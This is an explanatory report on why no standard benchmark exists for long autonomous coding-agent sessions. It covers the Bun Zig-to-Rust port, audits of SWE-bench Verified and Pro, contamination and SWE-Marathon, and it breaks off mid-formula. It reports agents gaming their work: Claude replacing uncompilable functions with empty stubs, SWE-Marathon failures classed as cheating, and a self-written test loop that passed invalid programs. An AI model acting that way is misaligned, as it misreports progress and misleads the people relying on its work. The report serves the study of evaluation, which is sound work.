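# Measuring performance in long autonomous coding sessions: why there is no standard benchmark and what a usable one would need

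## What a long coding session is and how a benchmark scores one

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by itself, reading files, running commands and editing code in a loop until it marks the work as finished or reaches a limit. In 2026, developers leave agents to work on one project for hours or days. People who want to choose between agents, or track how fast they are improving, need to measure how well agents do this work. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A session is all the work an agent does on one codebase, from the first request to the last. Many benchmarks exist for long sessions, but none has become standard in the way some did for short coding tasks.

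### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, a request to do something such as list a folder or run the tests. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Fixing a bug might involve searching for a function, reading the file, changing two lines, running the tests, reading the failure, changing a third line and running the tests again. The loop ends when the model sends a message with no tool call, so the model's output normally determines when the work is treated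 as done.

Each new prompt contains all of the old one plus the latest output, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers bill by them. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request, enough to fill the window. Before that happens, the harness compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a much shorter stand-in. In early versions of Codex, the user had to ask for this and the model wrote a summary. Later versions compact the conversation automatically once the prompt passes a set size.

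Compaction loses detail, so harness builders have tried other ways to preserve it. Anthropic has used one agent to break a specification into a task list and another to build the features one at a time and leave written files for the next session. InfoQ (2026) reported that, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an experimental mechanism that lets Codex keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for requirements and test results. With either approach, an agent late in a session works partly from a record of its earlier work, and the quality of that record depends on both the harness and the model.

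### One real session: porting Bun

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running, building and testing JavaScript programs. Until May 2026 most of it was written in Zig, a programming language in which the programmer must make sure that memory is freed exactly once. Mistakes in doing this had regularly caused crashes and memory leaks in Bun. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, moved 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days with Anthropic's model Claude. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release model for much of the job, so he is an interested party, though his account is unusually detailed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called the work "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

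Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long the memory for every data field in the program had to last. They ported three files as a trial, then the other 1,445. At the peak, about 64 instances of Claude ran at once in small teams. In each team, one instance wrote code, two looked for bugs in it without seeing the writer's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections.

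The work went wrong several times. Two minutes into the full run, the agents were disrupting one another with version-control commands. Later, when Sumner wanted the code to compile, Claude substituted empty stubs for functions that would not compile. Sumner responded by changing the instructions that drove the loop and left the code to the agents. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On May 14 the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no test skipped or deleted.

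Claude did the port well, judging by the tests. Bun's suite makes more than a million checks, and because it is written in TypeScript, it could test both the Zig and Rust versions. Yet users and developers later found 19 regressions, or things that had worked before the port and then broke. One came from a line that combined a check with work the program needed. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust omits the equivalent from release builds, so a feature that worked for developers broke for users. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 and says the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

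The other ways of judging the port use different units. Sumner reports that anyone who understood the Zig code can follow the Rust, since the agents translated it nearly line by line. However, about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer has to ensure memory safety that the compiler cannot check. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. It is less clear whether the agents saved that labour, because Sumner also writes that the team would never have done the port by hand and would realistically have kept fixing bugs one by one. Sumner, who knew the codebase intimately, also watched the loops for most of the 11 days, so the result reflects both his work and Claude's, and nobody knows what Claude would have produced with a less expert supervisor.

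There is no agreed way to weigh these against each other, for example to decide whether a port that costs half as much but has twice the regressions is better. No one ran the same port with a different model, so there is no result to compare it with. This was also an easy case to judge because the old program defined what the new one should do, and most long work has no such reference. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks overlap, their goals shift along the way, and people may disagree at the end about whether someone did the job well.

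### Three meanings of "long"

The Bun port was long in human working time (an estimated three engineer-years), clock time (11 days) and tokens (about 79 billion). Of those tokens, 72 billion were repeats of earlier prompt text, for which the provider could reuse its previous computation. The share of repeats is this high because the loop sends the old prompt again on every pass.

People call a benchmark long based on expert working time, clock time or token count, but these measures do not rise together. Sixty-four agents working in parallel fit far more work into a day than one does. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets project-sized tasks that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Agents get between 2 and 10 hours of clock time and use 27.2 million tokens on average. Token counts also depend heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens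 per run in one harness and 4.8 million in another. A high token count may therefore indicate a demanding task or an inefficient harness.

Human working time stays the same whichever agent attempts the task, which is why the research group METR based its "time horizon" on it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human hours, at which it is expected to succeed half the time. But human working time is the slowest and most expensive of the three to measure, and many benchmarks rely on estimates.

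### The parts of a benchmark task

To turn the Bun port into a benchmark task, someone would need to write an instruction telling the agent to reproduce the old program's behaviour in Rust without calling the old program. They would also need an environment, normally a container, that packages the source code, compilers and tools so that every run starts from the same state. Finally, they would have to set a budget in hours, tokens or money, because an agent with no limit could run indefinitely.

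The verifier is the program that determines whether a run succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the record of what an agent did from the outcome it left behind. If a booking agent writes that it has booked a flight, the verifier should check whether the reservation exists in the database. For code, checking the outcome usually means running tests. Sumner's agents could see Bun's tests and worked until the tests passed, which is sensible in real work. In a benchmark, visible tests can encourage code that fits those tests and little else, so designers keep some or all of the scoring tests hidden. Desai and colleagues give agents a visible set of tests in most tasks and score them with a stricter hidden set.

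A reference solution, a known correct answer, shows that the task is possible and that the verifier accepts a correct result. Desai and colleagues also check that an agent that does nothing fails. These precautions catch real faults. Anthropic's engineers write that an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench found that instructions could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. They add that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more often broken than too hard. Sumner's port can serve as the reference solution for the Bun task, but it is public, so a future model may have trained on it.

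Last comes the score. Runs of the same agent on the same task vary, so testers repeat them. The solve rate is the share of runs that succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k runs, and the usual way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If c of n runs on a task succeeded, then for that task

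pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k runs, drawn at random from the n, include no success. With one success in four runs, pass@1 is 1/4, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2, and pass@4 is 1. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

The choice between the two measures matters more as sessions get longer. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 10.1% of its runs (its solve rate) but solved 27.5% of the tasks at least once in four tries. A user can generate four versions of a ten-line function and keep the one that works. Few people will pay for four sessions that each take a day and cost hundreds of dollars, and those who do would still need a reliable way to pick the good one. The solve rate is therefore closer to what a user gets from a long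 session.

### From one function to a chain of requests

The tasks in these benchmarks have grown larger as models have improved. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, contains 164 hand-written problems. Each gives the model the opening line of a Python function and a short description, and the model writes the rest. The code counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests, of which there are 7.7 on average. Chen and colleagues used tests instead of the older method of comparing the code's text with a reference solution, because two programs can look different and do the same thing. OpenAI's Codex model at the time solved 28.8% of the problems on a single try.

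Two years later, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on bug reports and feature requests. It collected 2,294 of these from 12 open-source Python projects, together with the change that had resolved each one. The codebases average 438,000 lines and the reference solutions 32.8, so much of the difficulty lies in finding where to make the change. A solution must pass tests that failed before the original fix, without breaking others that already passed. In the first experiments, a search program selected some files and the model wrote its change in a single attempt, with no agent loop. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Within a few years, agents were solving more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, although scores on that version have since lost credibility.

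Terminal-Bench extended the work beyond editing code. The version in its 2026 paper has 89 tasks in which an agent works at a command line, for example to build the Linux kernel from source or train a small model, and the verifier inspects the state of the container at the end. SWE-Marathon uses the same kind of environment for whole projects, such as a C compiler or a working copy of the chat program Slack. In *SWE-Marathon*, a conference talk on the benchmark, Desai (2026) says that a weak test adds a little noise to a short benchmark, but an agent that has hours to work can search for the weakness and exploit it.

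All of these tasks consist of a single request. In Multi-step SWE, the agent receives 5 to 15 requests in a row, each with a budget of 2 to 4 hours, and starts each new one from the code as it stood at the end of the last. One task has the agent write an interpreter for Lua 5.1 and then update it, release by release, to 5.5. The first request in another task has a reference solution of about 37,000 lines, more than a thousand times the SWE-bench average. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) instead creates long sessions by taking 75 existing tasks and having a simulated user introduce the work to the agent over a conversation.

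### What would make a benchmark a standard

A benchmark serves as a standard when model developers and outside testers use it widely, their runs are comparable, and people trust the scores. Runs are comparable when they use the same edition of the tasks, the same budget, and either the same harness or harnesses that differ in known ways. Trusting the scores means trusting that agents that passed did the intended work and that failures weren't caused by faults in the test.

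Wide use alone does not make a benchmark's scores comparable. Terminal-Bench is widely used, and in the summer of 2026 *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported a score of 43.5% for Claude Opus 5 on version 3.0. In September, OpenAI reported 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but that score can't be compared directly with the first because it was on version 4.0. New versions are hard to avoid, because once the leading scores cluster near the top, a benchmark can no longer distinguish between strong models and people stop using it.

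There are already many candidate benchmarks for long sessions. Zeng and colleagues list five others built on chains of dependent changes, all from 2026, and several made of single long tasks. These benchmarks score runs differently. DeepSWE marks each task pass or fail, FrontierSWE gives continuous partial credit, and Multi-step SWE counts a run as a success only if every request in the chain passes. None yet combines wide use, comparable runs and trusted scores.

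## Tasks taken from open-source history: how SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro lost their standing

The easiest way to get realistic coding tasks is to reuse work that programmers have already done. Open-source projects keep a public record of their bugs, fixes and tests, and a program can turn that record into thousands of tasks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both use this method, and they came closer than any other benchmarks to being the standard measure of coding agents. OpenAI, which had created the first and recommended the second, withdrew its support from both within five months in 2026.

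### How a past change becomes a task

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository on GitHub. A user who finds a bug reports it by opening an issue. A developer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it.

To build the original SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. For each of these, a program added the new tests to the code as it stood before the change and ran them, then applied the rest of the change and ran them again. A pull request stayed in only if at least one test went from failing to passing. About one in 40 of the pull requests collected met all these conditions.

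The issue text, 195 words on average, becomes the instruction, and the merged change, without its tests, becomes the reference solution. The verifier consists mainly of the change's new tests, which the agent never sees, and a median of 51 older tests per task that check whether the agent broke anything.

### Why the instruction and the tests disagree

Suppose a recipe program lists "1/2 cup flour" and "0.5 cup flour" as two separate items on a shopping list, and a user reports this in an issue. The developer who fixes it writes a new function, `to_decimal`, and a test that calls `to_decimal("1/2")` and expects 0.5. An agent that gets only the user's report might instead convert the amounts to decimals inside the existing function that builds the list. This corrects the shopping list, but the test crashes because the agent's code has no `to_decimal` function, and the agent scores zero.

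The developer wrote the test after the fix, to check that particular fix, which was reasonable within a project where anyone with a question could ask. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* traces most of the trouble to the fact that people wrote the issues, changes and tests for one another, often over long discussions, so the three do not always describe the same piece of work.

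The mismatch can also make a task too easy. Developers often discuss the fix in the issue. *SWE-Bench+*, an early manual check cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found the solution in the issue text or comments for 32.67% of the successful patches it examined. Tests may also cover only part of the change, so an incomplete fix can pass. When *SWE-Bench+* excluded passes that came from leaked solutions or weak tests, one agent's solve rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%.

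### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI knew about many of these faults in 2024. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* also describes test environments so hard to set up that correct solutions failed. The company hired 93 professional developers to screen 1,699 tasks, had three of them review each one independently, and kept 500. The result, SWE-bench Verified, soon appeared in nearly every announcement of a new model.

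By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

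The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests for the Python tool pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the instruction. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the instruction didn't describe. One change to the mathematics library SymPy, for instance, had fixed three issues, but the instruction described only the third. A further 5.1% had other faults.

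The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them, and broken tasks are more common among those. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that this is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. That is probably a fair estimate of how many tasks reject correct work, since o3 could reliably pass the tests in the other 362. It is little help in estimating how many tasks have tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those tasks and the audit left them out.

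Even 16.4% is a lot for a benchmark at this stage. If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks honestly, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Faulty tasks therefore make a benchmark saturate sooner, because the best scores cluster near a ceiling that is well below 100%.

### What the models remembered

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is badly exposed to it, since its projects are public and popular, and developers train models on this kind of code. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of it by comparing how models did on tasks from before and after the start of that year. Most models did about equally well on both, but they solved fewer than 5% of the tasks even when given the right files, so the comparison could not have revealed much.

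For its 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could recall each task in Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task to prompt each model. Because GPT-5 could see the answers, another model checked that its prompts had not revealed them. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact wording from the task, in at least some cases. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the task's description and the complete fix.

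This proves that models remember some tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raises their scores. The academic evidence is also indirect. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2025 study in which models recalled the paths of SWE-bench files up to 76% of the time, against at most 53% for files from outside the benchmark. Some of that gap could arise because SWE-bench uses famous projects, whose code models would know well even without the benchmark.

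Memory matters most on the faulty tasks, because a model that has seen the developer's fix only has to remember a word or two that another model would have to guess. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions don't ask for. GPT-5.2 added it, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

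Scores have since gone well past 83.6%. In June 2026 the independent tester vals.ai measured Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). If the audit is right that 82 tasks are faulty, the model must have passed at least 57 of them. Some of those passes may be good guesses based on the project's naming habits, but memory very likely played a part too.

Verified had other limits. Brand and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe it as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches it studied. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

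### How SWE-bench Pro tried to fix the problem

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in 2025, with tasks meant to be longer, clearer and harder to memorise. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) notes that 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Pro's tasks need changes of at least ten lines, and the reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. The paper says such work may take a professional hours or even days.

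To reduce contamination, Scale AI took the open-source tasks in SWE-bench Pro only from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. It expected this to deter companies from training on the code. It also bought private code from startups. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks: a public set of 731, a secret set of 858, and a commercial set of 276 for which Scale AI publishes only scores.

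SWE-bench Pro addresses the mismatch between instruction and tests by having people write more of the instruction. Each task comes with a rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of any functions the tests will call. In the recipe example, the agent would be told to write a function called `to_decimal`. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them.

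Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the agent lacks the extra detail. That is surely part of the cause, but a list of requirements also settles questions the agent would otherwise have to work out. Deciding what a vague request means is a large part of a programmer's work, and the benchmark measures less of this skill when the instructions are more detailed. The problem is harder to avoid in tasks for long sessions, since a bigger change has more details that the tests might depend on.

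### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI reports that scores on Pro's public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two figures come from different conditions. The first matches Deng and colleagues' result for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort with a spending limit of $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under that limit and 41.8% in the paper's main results. Tech Jack Solutions notes that the 80.3% is Anthropic's own figure for Claude Fable 5, run in Anthropic's harness. Models improved a great deal in those months, but by less than the 57-point difference suggests.

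In its second audit, OpenAI used an automated filter to check the instructions, tests and past attempts for all 731 public tasks, and the filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated why models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, forming their own view before reading the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

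OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Tests that are too strict and reject correct solutions over details the instruction never gave.
- Instructions that leave out something the tests check and that an agent could not reasonably work out.
- Tests that cover too little, so that an incomplete solution passes.
- Instructions that point the wrong way. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instruction called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

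The engineers and the agents disagreed most about the third kind of fault. The engineers judged it to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents judged it to be so in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both totals exclude any faults the filter overlooked.

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation of five months earlier. It did not name a replacement.

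### Whether to believe the auditor

OpenAI sells coding models and had reason to dislike SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had scored 31 points on a subset of Pro in an index run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, and between 64 and 84 on the index's other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with another benchmark in June, that system's overall score rose from 65 to 76. The retraction, dated July 8, came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

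Others had found the same faults earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI first recommended Pro, examined 100 random tasks with Claude's help. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, from a project called flipt, the original developers had mistakenly made the "is not one of" operator do the same as "is one of", and their tests required this mistake, so an agent that followed the instruction correctly would fail. A second person, who had audited the whole set, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable and had reported this to the benchmark's maintainers without getting a reply.

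In *TestJack*, university researchers Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked whether passing runs had met the task's requirements. For each run, an AI agent listed what the instruction required and wrote new tests for anything the code seemed to get wrong. A new test counted only if the reference solution passed it and the code being checked failed it. A second AI agent, judging from the instruction alone, threw out tests of behaviour the instruction hadn't asked for. By this standard, 7.6% of passing runs on Verified and 29.2% on Pro broke a requirement. Counting those runs as failures lowered the Pro solve rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they ran, from 51.4% to 36.4%.

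This standard is strict, since one missed edge case fails a run, and it relies on a language model to decide what the instruction requires. Even so, the results show that some of Pro's tests reject good work while others accept bad work. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out or to affect every model equally.

### The makers' reply

Scale AI responded in October 2026 with a repaired public set. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) went further than OpenAI had in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and removing 89. They counted each task once, under its main fault.

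| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check the wrong thing | 1 | 33 |
| Verifier or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most of the 228 verifier repairs only changed grading files, for example to run the tests for one package instead of the whole project, so the total of 480 does not mean that two thirds of the old scores were wrong. The 119 repairs in the first row have more effect on what agents have to do. Most of them add a short detail to the instruction, such as an exact value or name.

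Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the faults that the audits had flagged. When they rewrote an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text. The rewrite was accepted only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This is a much better check than asking a reviewer whether an instruction looks clear, because a reviewer who already knows the task can fill in missing details without noticing.

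After the repairs, the benchmark was saturated. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%), with a limit of 50 minutes per task. Much of the original's apparent room for improvement had come from its faults. In a group of 27 tasks whose instructions the engineers corrected, every system tested before the repairs had failed 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. Dan and colleagues also identified 51 harder tasks, on which scores run from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these do not separate the top four systems. They argue that V2 is still useful for comparing cheaper models, and for comparing cost and speed. That seems right, but neither use helps anyone decide which of the best agents to trust with a week of work.

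V2 also leaves two old problems in place: some tests are too lenient, and models may have been trained on the published fixes. The engineers wrote no new tests and, with one exception, dealt with weak ones by removing the task. Yao and colleagues ran each original Pro task twice and found 219 cases in which bad work passed, so at least 110 tasks let some through. V2 dropped only 89 tasks in all, so some lenient tests remain unless many of those judgements are wrong. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes predate the models they tested. When OpenAI probed Pro in February, it found fewer and milder signs of recall than in Verified, and no model produced a complete fix word for word, but the fixes had been public for longer when newer models were trained.

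### Private tasks

The obvious defence against memorisation is to keep the tasks secret, as Scale AI does with its commercial set. Morph, a vendor that tracks these scores, listed a best result of 51.5% on that set in September 2026, against 61.5% on the public set. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from memorisation, because the startups' code may be harder or its tests may have different faults.

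Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. The LessWrong author and Yao and colleagues could check Pro only because Scale AI had published 731 tasks. Users of a private set have to trust its makers about its quality, and the makers may not know about the faults themselves. Verified's makers took 18 months to publish an audit of it. One compromise is to publish part of the set and let independent reviewers inspect the rest under a confidentiality agreement.

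Unpublished tasks can still have public answers. Artificial Analysis now uses FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition with 132 unpublished tasks that reward changes a maintainer would merge. Because the tasks come from real open-source projects and agents have internet access while they work, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* includes a check for agents that look up the original change and gives them a score of zero. Checks of this kind cannot detect a fix that the model learned in training.

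### Regular renewal

Jimenez and colleagues had hoped to avoid contamination by continually adding new tasks and testing models on issues newer than their training data. *SWE-rebench* (2025) automated the collection of tasks from Python projects, and *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extended it to 20 languages. The second version reduced 29.5 million pull requests to 32,079 working tasks. Checking them took about 26,400 hours of computing, which a large laboratory can afford.

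Open-source history supplies plenty of tasks, but not for long sessions. The median task in *SWE-rebench V2* changes 34 lines in three files, and only a tenth change more than about 180 lines. Developers prefer small pull requests that colleagues can review, so a project that took months will be spread over hundreds of them. The tasks also date from 2014 to 2025, and only those newer than a model's training data are uncontaminated for that model. Automated collection also brings in the same kind of tests that caused problems in Verified and Pro, with fewer people to check them.

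Frequent renewal also brings back the problem of Terminal-Bench's successive versions. Artificial Analysis launched its coding index in May 2026 with a subset of SWE-bench Pro. It switched to DeepSWE in June, to FrontierCode in October and to a new version of FrontierCode in November. Each change had a good reason but made new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. Running a few older agents on every new edition would make comparison possible, but it would require more runs.

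### Tasks written by experts

When OpenAI retracted its recommendation, it called for benchmarks that experienced developers write to test models. Someone who writes the instruction, solution and tests together can make sure they agree, and a new task has no public fix for a model to have memorized. Task writers can also start from an existing specification, as with the Lua interpreter in Multi-step SWE.

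This probably reduces unfair failures, but bad work still passes. DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that come with pull requests, yet Yao and colleagues found that 43.5% of passing runs broke a requirement, a higher share than on Pro. The share on SWE-Marathon was 53.6%, though that figure is based on only 28 passing runs from two tasks.

One DeepSWE task has the agent extend a small programming language so that users can assign values to a list in reverse order. One agent's code passed every official test but gave the wrong answer when a program assigned a list to itself in reverse, because the code overwrote values it still needed. The tests missed this case, although the instruction covered it. Larger tasks have more such edge cases, and an author who writes tests in advance has to imagine where an agent will go wrong. When Yao and colleagues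 used a tool that strengthens tests before any runs, it caught about a tenth of the incorrect solutions that had passed and that their own method had found by examining the agents' code. For tasks that take days, it may be more realistic to keep adding tests as agents make new mistakes, and to rescore the old runs.

### Published checklists

A checklist can at least make the faults harder to overlook. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, based on a study of 17 widely used benchmarks. The first part, task validity, means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the skill being tested, so the benchmark's maker should, for example, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and supply a program that solves the task. The second, outcome validity, means that a passing score indicates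 success. For code, the checklist calls for manual checks of the tests and measurements of how much of the code they exercise. The third part covers reporting, including known limits.

When they applied it to ten popular benchmarks, they found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven and gaps in the reporting of all ten. On an airline-booking benchmark called τ-bench, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, because some requests were impossible and the right response was to leave the booking unchanged. The do-nothing check that SWE-Marathon's makers use would have exposed this flaw before release.

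Some benchmark makers now assess their own benchmarks against the list. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve published machine-learning results, goes through the list's three parts and names the benchmark's main gap, the lack of a comparison with human researchers. This helps readers decide how far to trust a score. But the list gives a point for each item done, however well or badly it was done. Zhu and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified as their example for the item on having people check the tests.

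## Single tasks that last for hours

Pull requests are too small to keep an agent busy for a day, so several groups have written much larger assignments. As in SWE-bench, the agent gets one request and is scored once, on its final result. It works for hours with no further contact. A large project needs many more tests than a bug fix, and the benchmark's designers have to decide how much credit to give a project that is nearly finished.

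### SWE-Marathon's twenty projects

SWE-Marathon, released in June 2026, has 20 tasks by 11 contributors. Desai and colleagues sort them into four groups.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Example | What has to hold for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting or reproducing existing software | 8 | Write a C compiler in Rust | About 900 test programs behave as they do with the standard compiler gcc |
| Cloning a web product | 5 | Build a Slack-style chat service that runs on three servers | Tests of messaging and crash recovery pass, and so does a trial in a browser |
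| Machine-learning engineering | 5 | Train a small language model to follow instructions better | Its score on a public test rises from about 0.26 to at least 0.45 |
| Optimisation | 2 | Arrange a program's operations by hand for a simulated processor | The output is correct and takes fewer than 1,250 clock cycles |

One test suite can't cover all of this, so many of the tasks combine several kinds of checks. For the chat service, the first stage sends messages through all three servers, checks that they stay in order, and kills one server to see whether the other two keep working. In the second stage, an AI agent opens the product in a browser and tries to do what a user would, such as signing up and posting a message. A separate judge scores what the agent finds. The task's score is the lower of the two stage scores. One run passed the first stage but failed the task because the browser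 agent found that users could not get past the registration window.

Desai and colleagues argue that without the visible tests that come with most tasks, the instruction for a project of this size would have to specify far too much, because the agent would lack the feedback engineers normally get as they work. SWE-bench Pro addresses the same problem with longer instructions.

Before accepting a task, reviewers usually ran strong agents on it three times, then read the logs to see whether failures came from the agent or the task. They also had another agent look for ways to cheat.

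Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five runs per task, for 1,300 runs in all. No combination solved 30% of the tasks, and the best solved 26%, according to their conference talk. The models tested were from the first half of 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the public leaderboard has changed since.

Runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens, but a few very long ones raised that figure. The median run used 7.6 million and the largest 877 million. Longer runs did not do better. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. Some of the extra length was repetition, and in one run the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Among runs in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the solve rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as these streaks grew longer. The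 streaks may be a symptom of being stuck rather than the cause of failure, but they show that an agent can be active for hours and make little progress.

### Why the agents failed

Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the logs of 746 failed runs on ten of the tasks to find out what went wrong. They set aside 220 runs in which the system had crashed or the evidence was unclear, and assigned one main cause to each of the other 526. The cause was code that did not work in 41.6% of these runs, running out of time in 31.4%, cheating in 15.4%, stopping early in 7.6% and weak self-checking in 4.0%.

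The paper's abstract attributes failures mainly to weak self-checking, declaring tasks infeasible, and stopping early. In the counts of main causes, however, broken code and lack of time were common. One reason for the mismatch is that the counts allow only one main cause per run. When GPT-5.5 marked every problem it found, 524 of the 526 failures included some gap in the agent's checking. That figure explains little, since almost any agent that hands in broken code has failed to catch the fault. The counts also have no separate category for declaring a task infeasible, and an agent that refuses after a brief look is counted as stopping early.

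The individual cases are more informative than the percentages. Near the end of its time, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a C compiler that still failed 2 of the 780 visible tests, and it scored zero. On another task, the same model was extending an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. The test loop it wrote reported 34,212 passes and no failures, but the loop had let through invalid programs that the official tests required the interpreter to reject.

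The analysis has two weaknesses. The only judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the models under test. The ten tasks include none of the product clones, which are probably the closest to what many customers would ask an agent to build. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026), an extension from August, is about building whole software products.

### Giving credit for part of the work

SWE-Marathon's official score is zero for both the compiler with two failures and an empty folder. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each task into subtasks and scores them separately. It has 46 tasks in nine fields, with a 90-minute limit for most models. In many of the tasks, the agent has to diagnose and repair a deliberately broken project, such as a program that finds extreme events in climate data.

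At the end of a run, the verifier gives each subtask k a score r_k between 0 and 1. The score for the whole task is the weighted average

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K),

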